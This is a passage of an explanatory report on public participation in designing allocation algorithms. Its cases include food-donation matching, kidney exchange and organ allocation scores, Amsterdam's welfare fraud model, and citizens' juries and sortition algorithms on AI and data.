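| Median income of clients' area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random was enough to spread donations evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but it ignored need. The algorithm sent more food to poorer areas without longer drives. The simulation included only some of the limits that dispatchers face, such as opening hours and the types of food an organisation accepts, so it may overstate the algorithm's performance. It measured the gains against the dispatchers' habits, and engineers working alone might have achieved the same gains, so the results do not show that participation caused them.

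The researchers built the tool into the charity's existing software, but they tested it only on past data and said the next step was to deploy it in the field. *The Right to AI* (2025), a position paper that draws on nine participatory projects, still lists this project's outcome as a prototype. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes, but does not implement, the same voting method for AI systems that many groups build together.

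### What the participants thought

Every participant said that the charity's openness and its inclusion of several groups made both the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer and more trustworthy. One volunteer contrasted this approach with "somebody sitting at a desk" working it out alone. Eight participants came to see the charity more favourably, some because they had experienced how hard the choices were. One donor thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, but a whole city could not get to know them in this way.

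The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned that the volunteers' models varied widely. The staff also found that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour mid-sized or large organisations.

The people who gave these reactions had volunteered, most had spent many hours on the project, and they were talking to the researchers who built the system. *WeBuildAI* does not compare them with people who had only heard about the algorithm, whose trust a charity also needs.

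### Public judgements in a kidney exchange

A kidney exchange helps patients whose willing living donor is incompatible with them. Two patients can swap donors, or several can form a longer cycle, and an algorithm searches for the best set of swaps. Committees often set ad hoc weights that favour some patients. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to derive the weights from public judgements instead.

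The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A hundred people each named four attributes that ought to affect who gets a kidney and four that ought not. Age came first with 80 mentions, partly because the instructions gave it as an example, followed by health-related behaviour (53) and general health (44). The researchers kept these three and chose two values for each: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people then chose between the patients in every possible pair of the eight resulting types.

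The team turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people choose patient i over patient j is:

P(i over j) = pᵢ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ)

| Age | Drinks | Skin cancer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | one a month | no | 1.000 |
| 30 | one a month | in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | five a day | no | 0.103 |
| 70 | one a month | no | 0.070 |
| 30 | five a day | in remission | 0.036 |
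| 70 | one a month | in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | five a day | no | 0.011 |
| 70 | five a day | in remission | 0.003 |

The model predicts, for example, that people would choose the first patient over the second 81% of the time, since 1 ÷ 1.236 = 0.81.

The scores only break ties. The algorithm first ignores them and finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions that reach this number, it then picks the one with the highest total score. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. Only one of those two can swap with the first patient. The standard algorithm may pick either one, while the modified algorithm picks the one with the higher score. The modified algorithm never reduces the number of transplants to favour a patient, because the survey had no question on whether two patients of one kind should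 outweigh three of another.

In simulations of five years of matching, both algorithms matched about 62% of the patients. The standard algorithm matched every kind of patient at about that rate. The one that used the scores matched patients in the highest-scoring group nearly twice as often as those in the lowest-scoring group. The three highest-scoring groups gained and the three lowest lost. Almost all the change fell on pairs that were already hard to match, because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. Although the scores only broke ties, they could sharply reduce an already poor chance of a match for an elderly heavy drinker with type O blood.

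The order in which the scores ranked patients mattered much more than the size of the scores. When the team replaced the scores with weights falling in tiny equal steps from 1 to 0.993, the results were nearly the same. But the order depends on how one models the survey answers. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version that adds up separate weights for age, drinking and health, and it ranked the young heavy drinker without cancer above the young light drinker with cancer, contrary to what people had chosen in the survey. The simulations avoided this by scoring each kind of patient directly, but the number of kinds grows quickly as attributes are added, and ten attributes with two values each would make 1,024.

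Respondents also had to pick one patient every time, so they could not say that the exchange should break ties at random. When Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an option for driverless cars, people usually chose it. Freedman and colleagues do not advise using their weights in a real exchange. They want patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff to take part, with expert advice on matters such as the prognosis for skin cancer.

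### What the formulas leave out

Three of the people behind the exchange study later helped to examine the assumptions of such models. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Half of them applied thresholds or otherwise treated a factor as more than a simple quantity. One counted only whether a patient had dependants, since losing a parent seemed an enormous loss whether it happened to one child or two. Someone who thinks this way might choose as follows:

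| | Patient A | Patient B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | no dependants, gains 20 years | one dependant, gains 10 years | B |
| Pair 2 | one dependant, gains 20 years | two dependants, gains 10 years | A |

In both pairs, B has one more dependant and gains ten fewer years. A weighted sum of these two factors therefore favours the same patient both times, whatever the weights, so it gets one of the choices wrong. Other participants let one factor change the importance of another, for example by counting dependants only if the patient was young.

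Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds about whether a factor mattered while explaining their reasons, and six were unsure of their judgements. Boerstler and colleagues had measured how often people's answers change. The interviews suggest that some of these changes happen because people are still working out what they think, so a designer might not want to average them away as noise. Seventeen of the 20 wanted AI to be used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

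Keswani and colleagues count both the food study and the exchange study among the work that assumes stable preferences and linear formulas. They did not test a better model, and three comparisons per person would have been too few to do so. Lee and colleagues tried neural networks and decision trees on their participants' answers, but the linear model predicted them best. A simple formula may therefore predict choices well enough and still describe people's reasons poorly, which matters if someone who is refused a kidney asks why. The food study went further than a survey by having participants write rules, examine their models and revise them. Four of the five who chose their handwritten rules did so because the rules handled the factors better, for instance by not giving ever more weight to larger organisations.

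*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares large language models' kidney allocation choices with human judgements. It reports that further training on human answers improved agreement and made the models more willing to express indecision, but they still misjudged when indecision was appropriate.

### Who could reject the result

| | Food donations | Kidney exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Staff, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations | Paid online respondents |
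| Who was missing | People who eat the food | Patients, donors, surgeons |
| Who chose the factors | Researchers, from those stakeholders mentioned most | Researchers, from those respondents mentioned most |
| Who could reject the result | Participants their own models, dispatchers each recommendation | Nobody outside the research team |

The kidney respondents received about a dollar each and did not check the scores or the simulations. Some might have answered differently had they known how much their choices would reduce an older patient's chances. The food participants could discard a model that misrepresented them, and they saw how the other groups' models differed from theirs. But Lee and colleagues describe no vote on the finished algorithm, and the charity decided whether to adopt it.

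One volunteer cared most about poverty, income and access to food, and discovered that the staff, who held nearly half the votes, gave these factors little weight. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it, but she trusted the charity less. She hoped the staff would notice the difference in the rankings on their screens and reconsider.

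## Public participation in government allocation systems

The Pittsburgh charity could choose whether to adopt its stakeholders' algorithm, and a pantry that disliked the result could look for food elsewhere. People cannot leave government allocation systems as easily, and the law limits how much an agency may let participants decide. How meaningful participation is in these systems depends on whom the agency consulted, when, on which choices, and what changed as a result.

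### Ten years of argument about kidneys

An American who needs a kidney and has no living donor joins a national waiting list. When a deceased donor's kidney becomes available, a computer ranks the candidates by rules that the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes under the supervision of a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). *Voices in the Code* (2022), by the scholar David Robinson, describes how the network made the present rules. His publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, lists patients, surgeons, clinicians, data scientists, public officials and advocates among those who worked on them between 2004 and 2014. Data & Society, a research institute that hosted a talk by Robinson, describes the process as highly transparent, with simulations and audits, and says the new rules took effect on 4 December 2014.

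Participants could debate whether kidneys should go where they would add the most years of life, which favours the young, or to whoever has waited longest, which gives older patients a better chance. An early model was driven by longevity. The rules that took effect use it more sparingly, offering the best fifth of kidneys first to the fifth of candidates with the longest expected survival. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Robinson concludes that public input was critical but that legal and political authorities set its limits, as they did for the kidney model.

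Robinson also found that the published documents alone did not make the process understandable, and that a few minutes' conversation with insiders changed his view of it. This helps to explain why the work took so long. Few people ill enough to need a transplant can attend meetings for ten years, so the patients who shaped the rules were probably unusual in their health, time or connections.

### How paired comparisons become a score

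The 2014 rules sort candidates into categories with hard boundaries, such as inside or outside a circle around the donor's hospital. The network has been trying to replace such categories for every organ with a single score that adds up all of a candidate's characteristics. This approach, which the network calls continuous distribution, requires somebody to decide how much each characteristic counts.

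The old categories also had weights, but they were unwritten. Farr (2022) reports that when the network reviewed its earlier lung rules, it realised that the distance between donor and recipient had carried 81% of the weight. To choose the new weights openly, the network used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method Thomas Saaty set out in 1980. Participants compare two factors at a time and rate how much more important one is, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

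Suppose a participant finds medical urgency three times as important as waiting time and five times as important as being near the donor, and waiting time three times as important as nearness. Each answer goes into a table, and its reciprocal goes into the opposite cell:

| | Urgency | Waiting time | Nearness | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 64% |
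| Waiting time | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Nearness | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 10% |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of its three numbers multiplied together, so for urgency it is the cube root of 15. The weights follow from:

weight of a factor = its geometric mean ÷ the sum of all the geometric means

Saaty's own calculation uses matrix algebra but gives the same weights when there are three factors. The participant's answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency counts three times as much as waiting and waiting three times as much as nearness, urgency should count nine times as much as nearness, but she said five. Her calculated weights fall between the two, at about six times.

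A candidate's score is a weighted sum, as in the food-donation models, with each factor rated from 0 to 1. Suppose candidate A is not urgent but has waited 12 years and lives beside the hospital, while candidate B has just joined the list, lives far away and is rated 0.5 for urgency. If 12 years earns the full rating for waiting, A gets 26 points for waiting and 10 for distance, a total of 36, and B gets 32 for urgency. If the full rating takes 24 years, A gets only 13 points for waiting, a total of 23, and B receives the organ. The rating scales can therefore matter as much as the weights. For kidneys, a committee and its working group spent much of 2020 and 2021 building those scales, before the public made any comparisons.

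A blog post on market design, *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021), objected that the weights would come from focus groups of interested parties. Even an impartial participant who says that urgency matters three times as much as waiting time cannot know how many people will die on the list as a result.

### Who compared the priorities

The network ran the kidney exercise online from 27 January to 23 March 2022. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys* (Larkin, 2022) reports 431 participants, of whom 65% were transplant hospital professionals, 10% were patients (including recipients and relatives) and about 1% were members of the general public. Of eight factors, including waiting time, being under 18 and having previously donated an organ, participants ranked medical urgency first and nearness to the donor last.

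Larkin warned the kidney committee that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey", because hospital staff outnumbered everyone else. The network also calculated the weights with each of six groups counting equally, and the committee members did the exercise themselves. In written comments, some participants objected to how a comparison was framed. One thought it wrong to compare children with adults who had long expected survival, since children would be expected to live longer. Another rejected the tradeoff, writing that the network should fix transport and give kidneys to those in most need.

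The committee was free to use or ignore all of this, and it then moved to a method that deals with outcomes directly. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a simulator that cut the time needed to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. Its developers presented the results of 50,000 policies and built a website where committee members could explore them. Members could then choose between forecasts of patient outcomes, which are easier to judge than abstract weights. The tool was built for the committee rather than for the hundreds of people who had done the comparisons.

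No kidney score has taken effect. In 2025 HRSA found that organs were often going to someone other than the next candidate in the ranking. The agency told the network to pause work on continuous distribution until it had corrected this problem (HRSA, *A Year in Review*, 2026). The first draft remedies were still under review in January 2026.

### A board overrules its lung committee

Lungs had moved to the new score in 2023, after a similar exercise. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early studies found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. But HRSA's preliminary analysis in October 2025 linked the new score to a rise in lungs allocated out of sequence. In November, the network's board decided to give more weight to nearness and ease of transport, which it calls placement efficiency, hoping to simplify allocation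 and improve compliance.

HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* gives the method. Placement efficiency went from 10% to 15%, and every other weight shrank in proportion, by a factor of 85/90:

| Goal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Access for children and former living donors | 25% | 23.6% |
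| Biology that makes matching hard | 15% | 14.2% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 15% |

The other weights fell only slightly, but distance now counts for much more relative to them. With everything else equal, the candidate with the best distance score could previously outrank someone whose urgency was higher by up to 40% of the scale (10 ÷ 25). That limit is now 64% (15 ÷ 23.6).

The lung committee, which includes elected transplant recipients as well as clinicians, had voted unanimously against the change. In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups wrote to the agency to complain that nobody had announced a public comment period. They cited the committee's modelling, which predicted more deaths on the waiting list, and argued that the problem of lungs being allocated out of sequence had largely resolved itself. The board adopted the new weights through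 an emergency procedure, and they took effect in May 2026. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* states that the weights apply while the proposal goes through the formal process, so the public is commenting on rules already in force.

The evidence the agency describes is a correlation, and the foundation advocates for the patients who stand to lose. A study in the journal *CHEST*, summarised by RT Magazine, gives some independent reason for concern about weighting distance. Among 3,917 candidates at 61 centres, those in the western United States had fewer effective donors available than those in parts of the Midwest and South. Giving more points for living near a donor could widen that gap.

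### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to take over the first screening and reduce needless investigations. It scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and referred those above a threshold to investigators.

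Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, found that the city's data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the plan when consulted. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, first saw the plan in autumn 2021, about two years into the work. But in March 2022 it told the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate.

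According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also called it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. The developers removed age and some other variables and continued. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. If he was right, improving the list of variables could not have resolved the council's objection to the pilot's purpose.

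City officials also chose what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares several measures on the first version of the model, including these two:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

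The model was biased against foreigners on the first measure and against Dutch citizens on the second. The city adopted the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That reason is defensible, but the city was settling the kind of tradeoff that Rahwan wanted society to negotiate. Elisabeth IJmker, an elected city council member, worried that the many safeguards had obscured political questions such as what bias is. She and her colleagues learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot, and she felt that the city was informing them, not asking for a vote.

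The developers had by then adjusted the training data until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. In the pilot of nearly 1,600 real applications, the bias came back in the other direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others.

The city's research platform says the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, but Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding faulty applications. Lighthouse's figures are more persuasive because they come from results the city itself calculated for the analysis, while the platform gives no numbers.

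Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000. Caseworkers do the screening again, and the city's own analysis had found their decisions to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city discontinued the Participation Council as of 2024.

The welfare clients' advice changed the variables, but the project continued for 20 months after the clients asked the city to end it. Groot Wassink stopped it because of the bias results, and the advice would not have obliged him to do so if those results had been good. The record therefore supports a narrower role for citizen participation than the crucial one the research platform describes. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested instead using an algorithm to find people who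 are entitled to benefits but do not apply.

### A score for child-welfare calls

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score in its child-welfare office since August 2016. When someone calls to report a concern about a child, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool combines the county's records and estimates how likely the child is to come to harm within two years. Call screeners consider the score alongside their own judgement when deciding whether to open an investigation. These calls involve problems such as poor supervision, truancy or unsanitary housing. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported more than 10,000 of them in 2016 and noted that some reflect poverty rather than abuse.

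Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes a process that began in 2014 with a call for proposals, which a team led from Auckland University of Technology won. The county lists community engagement, validation and ethical review among the steps before launch. It names the researchers, the evaluators and the two academics who judged the tool ethically appropriate, mainly because the tool was more accurate than earlier practice. It does not identify any group of parents, or any choice that residents made or changed.

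The county decided to build a predictive model before it awarded the contract, since its call for proposals asked how to use the county's data for predictive risk modelling. Later engagement could therefore affect how the county used the model more easily than whether it had one. The county has commissioned outside evaluations, which is more scrutiny than most such tools get, but an evaluator's approval is not consent from the families the tool scores. The tool remains in use.

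### The timetable that Boston dropped

Many school districts stagger their start times so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. Moving one school's start time can change how many buses the whole district needs. In 2017 three MIT researchers built an algorithm for Boston that searched an enormous number of possible timetables. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, present it as a way to reconcile transport costs with competing aims, such as sparing teenagers the early starts that harm their health.

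The district consulted people about those aims. Boston Public Schools reported survey responses from the parents of about 7,500 students and from about 2,100 staff, and comments at in-person meetings. Superintendent Tommy Chang said the community had asked for later high-school starts, according to Campus Safety's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018*. The School Committee unanimously approved the change on 6 December 2017.

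Parents then learned that the plan would change start times at 84% of the city's 125 schools and move one elementary school's from 9:30 to 7:15 in the morning. Within a week an online petition had more than 5,300 signatures, and hundreds of parents packed a School Committee meeting. The parents' group QUEST reproduced a statement calling the plan racially inequitable, although Boston's existing start times were inequitable too. On 22 December, 16 days after the vote, Chang announced that the district would not go ahead with the plan.

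Parents protested a timetable they had not seen when the survey asked for their preferences. A parent can sincerely favour later starts for teenagers and still be unable to get a six-year-old to school by 7:15, a problem she could not raise until she saw the new time. Publishing several draft timetables before the vote would have let parents object in time to affect the choice, and the software was well suited to producing them.

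The same team's program for planning bus routes caused no such conflict. Its goal was to run the same timetable with fewer buses, which hardly anyone disputes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the district cut its bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017 and used the program for at least two years.

### Changing the goal, stopping the project or commenting on details

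| System | Public input before launch | What it changed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US kidney rules | Patients, clinicians and advocates over ten years | The aim, within legal limits | In force since 2014 |
| US lung score | Paired comparisons and an advisory committee | Informed the weights | Reweighted in May 2026 against the committee's vote |
| US kidney score | 431 people, mostly hospital staff | Informed the committee | Paused |
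| Smart Check | Welfare clients' council | Removed some variables | Ended in 2023 |
| Allegheny tool | Engagement, without details | No named change | In use |
| Boston timetable | Survey and meetings | Informed the aims | Dropped in 2017 |

The makers of the kidney rules let participants contest the rules' aim before it was settled. In the scoring exercises, people could weigh factors that a committee had already selected. In Amsterdam, the clients' council rejected the system's aim, but it could only advise.

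Neither Boston's parents nor Amsterdam's welfare recipients had a formal veto, but the parents stopped the Boston project in about two weeks. There were many of them, and they could threaten to leave the city's schools. Amsterdam's Participation Council represented around 35,000 welfare recipients, who depend on the office that was building the system. This difference in bargaining power probably mattered more than the quality of either consultation. If so, an agency that relies on protest to reveal a bad plan will hear mostly from people who can leave.

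Ito (2018) cites Boston's system as one that disregarded working parents, and describes a project elsewhere that gave residents a veto from the start. The geneticist Kevin Esvelt wanted to engineer mice resistant to Lyme disease and release them on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard. He invited the islands' residents to govern the project and to end it whenever they chose, so his team might work for a decade or more on mice it could never release.

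## Citizens' juries and assemblies on AI and data

The organisers of a citizens' jury or assembly try to hear from people who would never join a protest. They choose participants by sortition, a lottery that they usually balance so that the group resembles the population. Participants hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Juries are smaller, often with about 12 to 24 members, while some assemblies have more than 100.

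### From the invitation to the official reply

Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, then draw the panel by lottery from those who accept. They usually pay the members, because otherwise only people who could afford several days off would come.

Expert witnesses then brief the panel. Partial witnesses argue for a position, and the organisers try to balance them with others who argue against it. Impartial witnesses give a neutral account of the subject. After questioning the witnesses, the members work with facilitators in small groups, where quieter people find it easier to speak. The groups draft recommendations, and the panel either votes on them or publishes the range of views.

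The body that commissioned the panel should publicly state which recommendations it will adopt and why it rejects the others. Most panels are advisory, so a reasoned reply may be the most their members can hope for, and the organisers usually cannot force that body to give one.

### Fair chances of a seat

Suppose that half of a city's adults have degrees, and that half of a ten-member panel should have them too. Among the volunteers, 80 have degrees and 20 do not. A plain lottery would give everyone a 10% chance, but the panel would have eight graduates on average. The organisers can instead reserve five places for each group:

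chance of a seat = places reserved for the group ÷ volunteers from the group

A graduate then has a 5 ÷ 80 = 6.25% chance of selection, and someone without a degree has a 5 ÷ 20 = 25% chance. This corrects an earlier imbalance, though the graduates might call it unfair. If the organisers invited 1,000 people from each group, an invited person from either group had, on average, a 0.5% chance of joining the panel.

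Real panels balance several characteristics at once, and each quota limits how the others can be filled. For example, a panel of two might need one man and one woman, exactly one of whom has a degree. Suppose the volunteers are ten women with degrees, one woman without, one man with a degree and one man without. Each woman with a degree can serve only with the man who has none, and the woman without a degree can serve only with the man who has one, so there are 11 possible panels.

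Older selection programs picked members one at a time, avoiding people who seemed likely to cause a broken quota later. A program of this kind might fill the scarcest seat first by drawing one of the two men at random. The alternative is to draw one of the 11 complete panels:

| Volunteer | Scarcest seat first | Drawing a complete panel |
|---|---|---|
| Each woman with a degree | 5% | 9.1% |
| Woman without a degree | 50% | 9.1% |
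| Man with a degree | 50% | 9.1% |
| Man without a degree | 50% | 90.9% |

No lottery that meets these quotas can give the least lucky volunteer more than 9.1%.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, built a program called LEXIMIN that finds such a lottery for real panels. It makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Leben's cars use nearly the same rule for chances of survival. The rule is easier to defend for panels because the number of seats is fixed, so raising one person's chance lowers other people's chances by the same total.

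The number of possible panels is usually far too large to list. LEXIMIN therefore starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and works out the fairest odds for drawing among them. It then searches for the panel that would improve fairness most, adds it and recalculates. When no further panel would help, it draws one at random. Flanigan and colleagues compared it with the program that the Sortition Foundation, a British nonprofit, had used before. These are four of their ten real cases:

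| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, old program | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 312 | 35 | 11.2% | at most 0.32% | 6.7% |
| 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

The old program mostly neglected volunteers with several characteristics common among the other volunteers. Such people accept invitations more often, but not often enough to make up for their lower chance of selection. In a typical case, the unluckiest volunteers had less than a hundredth of the average chance of being selected. Only 2 to 5% of invited people accept, so even someone who always accepted would volunteer at most 50 times as often as average.

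For a panel in Michigan, the team also turned LEXIMIN's selection probabilities into a public lottery over 1,000 numbered panels. Lottery machines drew the winning panel's three-digit number live, and volunteers could look up how many panels they were on. Someone on 47 panels had a 4.7% chance of being selected. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) later studied this kind of lottery as a way to make selection transparent.

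LEXIMIN can be manipulated. In the tiny panel, the man with a degree could raise his chance from 9% to 50% by claiming not to have one, and the woman without a degree would then have no chance. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) attributes this to LEXIMIN raising low chances without regard to high ones. Another rule, Minimax, limits the highest chance but often leaves many volunteers with none. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making the draw as random as the quotas allow, so that organisers would have to justify only the quotas.

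Quotas also guarantee places only for the groups that organisers list. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) notes that a panel with enough women and enough young people may still have too few young women. When at least 95% of invited people decline, those who agree to discuss AI probably differ from the rest in their interest in it, which no census records. Organisers can ask volunteers about their attitudes and balance those as well.

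### Accuracy or an explanation

In February 2019, two British citizens' juries considered whether AI systems should give an explanation even if that makes their decisions less accurate. The organisers recruited through adverts, mostly on a job website, and not by random invitation. From 451 applicants, they chose 18 jurors in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, matching them to the census and to a national survey's findings on automated decisions. Each juror received £500 for five days. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the juries' answers.

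The jurors considered four uses of AI and chose between three systems for each. System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain every step. System B matched the expert and could say which factors were important, but not how. System C beat the expert and explained nothing. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Use | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
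| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the stroke case, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and an explanation could wait. They gave accuracy less weight in recruitment, where they doubted there was one best person for a job and wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In the criminal justice case, which involved predicting who would reoffend, many distrusted the data and wanted people to be able to challenge a decision.

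In the kidney case, jurors reasoned that a patient mainly needs to know that there is a match. That is convincing for the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient the system keeps passing over has more reason to ask why. The choice of witnesses may have sharpened the contrast between health and other fields. In the health cases, jurors heard from a kidney patient and a stroke charity's support worker, while in the others they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruiters, but not from rejected applicants or suspects.

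Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were not very or not at all comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve. At least 18 of those 23 chose System C for strokes, since only five jurors voted against it. The two questions are too different to show that jurors changed their minds, but the results suggest that general unease about automation poorly predicts what people choose in a particular case.

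The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment, where Manchester's jurors split evenly among the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 chose System B. Even if the 36 jurors had been a random sample, System B's combined 20 votes would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, helped to fund the juries while it was preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions. It wrote the guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, and van der Veer and colleagues say their findings informed it. The guidance tells organisations to consider the context in which they use AI, which fits the jurors' view that the need for an explanation varies between fields.

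### Fifty people on biometrics

In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, set up a council to consider biometric technologies, which identify people by physical traits such as faces, voices and fingerprints. *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021) describes how 50 members in Bristol and Manchester took part in workshops, which totalled 60 hours and moved online during the pandemic. A recruitment agency found the members, and the institute looked for people whom biometrics might harm disproportionately, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. Police strategists, developers, regulators and campaigners spoke to the council.

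The members produced 30 recommendations. They wanted new legislation, an independent body with real powers, and no large-scale use before the law was in place. They also wanted people to be able to opt in or out of private companies' systems. The organisers collected the range of views without seeking a consensus, so some recommendations conflict. One is for 99% accuracy in police systems and 95% elsewhere, while another is for 100%, which no system could achieve.

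The institute had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, so it might have steered the members towards its own view. It hired a separate firm to facilitate the workshops, an independent evaluator, and an oversight group to check for balance. The members also accepted some uses that a campaigner might have opposed, including biometrics for national security.

In November 2022, the ICO brought its draft approach to biometrics back to 30 of the members, who discussed it online for just over five hours. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023), members thought the regulator had taken strong steps towards meeting their concerns, but they doubted it had enough power to enforce the rules, and many still wanted a new law. The ICO said the discussion had helped it to frame what the law expects of organisations. This is closer to a proper official reply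 than most panels get, but the ICO cannot pass the legislation members had recommended.

Parliament has been much slower. In May 2025, Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK* still described a patchwork of laws. The Home Office opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) on 4 December 2025, almost five years after the institute had published the recommendations. As William Page of the University of Birmingham points out in *Two cameras, two rules*, the consultation concentrates on law enforcement, whereas the council had also asked for rules on companies. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026), the official who oversees police biometrics, wrote that the new framework must include a meaningful regulatory regime, much as the council had recommended.

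The council probably deserves only a small share of the credit for the consultation. The Court of Appeal had found fundamental deficiencies in the law on police facial recognition in August 2020, before the council finished its work, and an independent legal review later called the law unfit for purpose.

### Panels beside a summit and an EU presidency

The campaign group Connected by Data ran the People's Panel on AI in November 2023, the same week that governments and companies met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. The Mozilla Foundation and others funded the panel (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI*). Members from across England heard from experts, attended public events on AI and followed news from the summit. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*).

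Nobody at the summit had asked the People's Panel on AI for advice. Two weeks after the summit, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) cited one outside reference to the panel, in an account of an event on AI and climate change, and asked readers to report others. This was too soon to judge the panel's influence, but the bulletin shows how much work the organisers had to do to find an audience. In *Let's give people power over AI*, Jeni Tennison and Tim Davies of Connected by Data defend such panels by arguing that decisions about AI at work and in communities should not belong to a privileged few.

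Belgium's foreign ministry commissioned a citizens' panel on AI for the country's presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024. Agence Europe (2024) reports that the organisers sent 16,000 invitations to recruit the 60 members. At the usual response rates, this would bring 320 to 800 volunteers. The members met over three weekends and wrote nine key messages calling for responsible and ambitious AI that serves everyone, according to the ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*.

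They also found some distance between their concerns and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as the Belgian EU Presidency's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* acknowledges. But EU negotiators had settled the Act's text in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met. Its members could still hope to influence how officials applied the law or what the EU did next. In Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, one member hoped for "concrete actions", and the presidency's coordinator praised the panel as a way to make policy meet people's expectations. If the ministry had convened the same 60 people a year earlier, the negotiators could have taken their criticism into account.

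### Forums with companies

Companies have sponsored larger exercises, usually with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Meta's Community Forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants, according to the *Science and Technology* page of Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, which houses the lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) presents the results.

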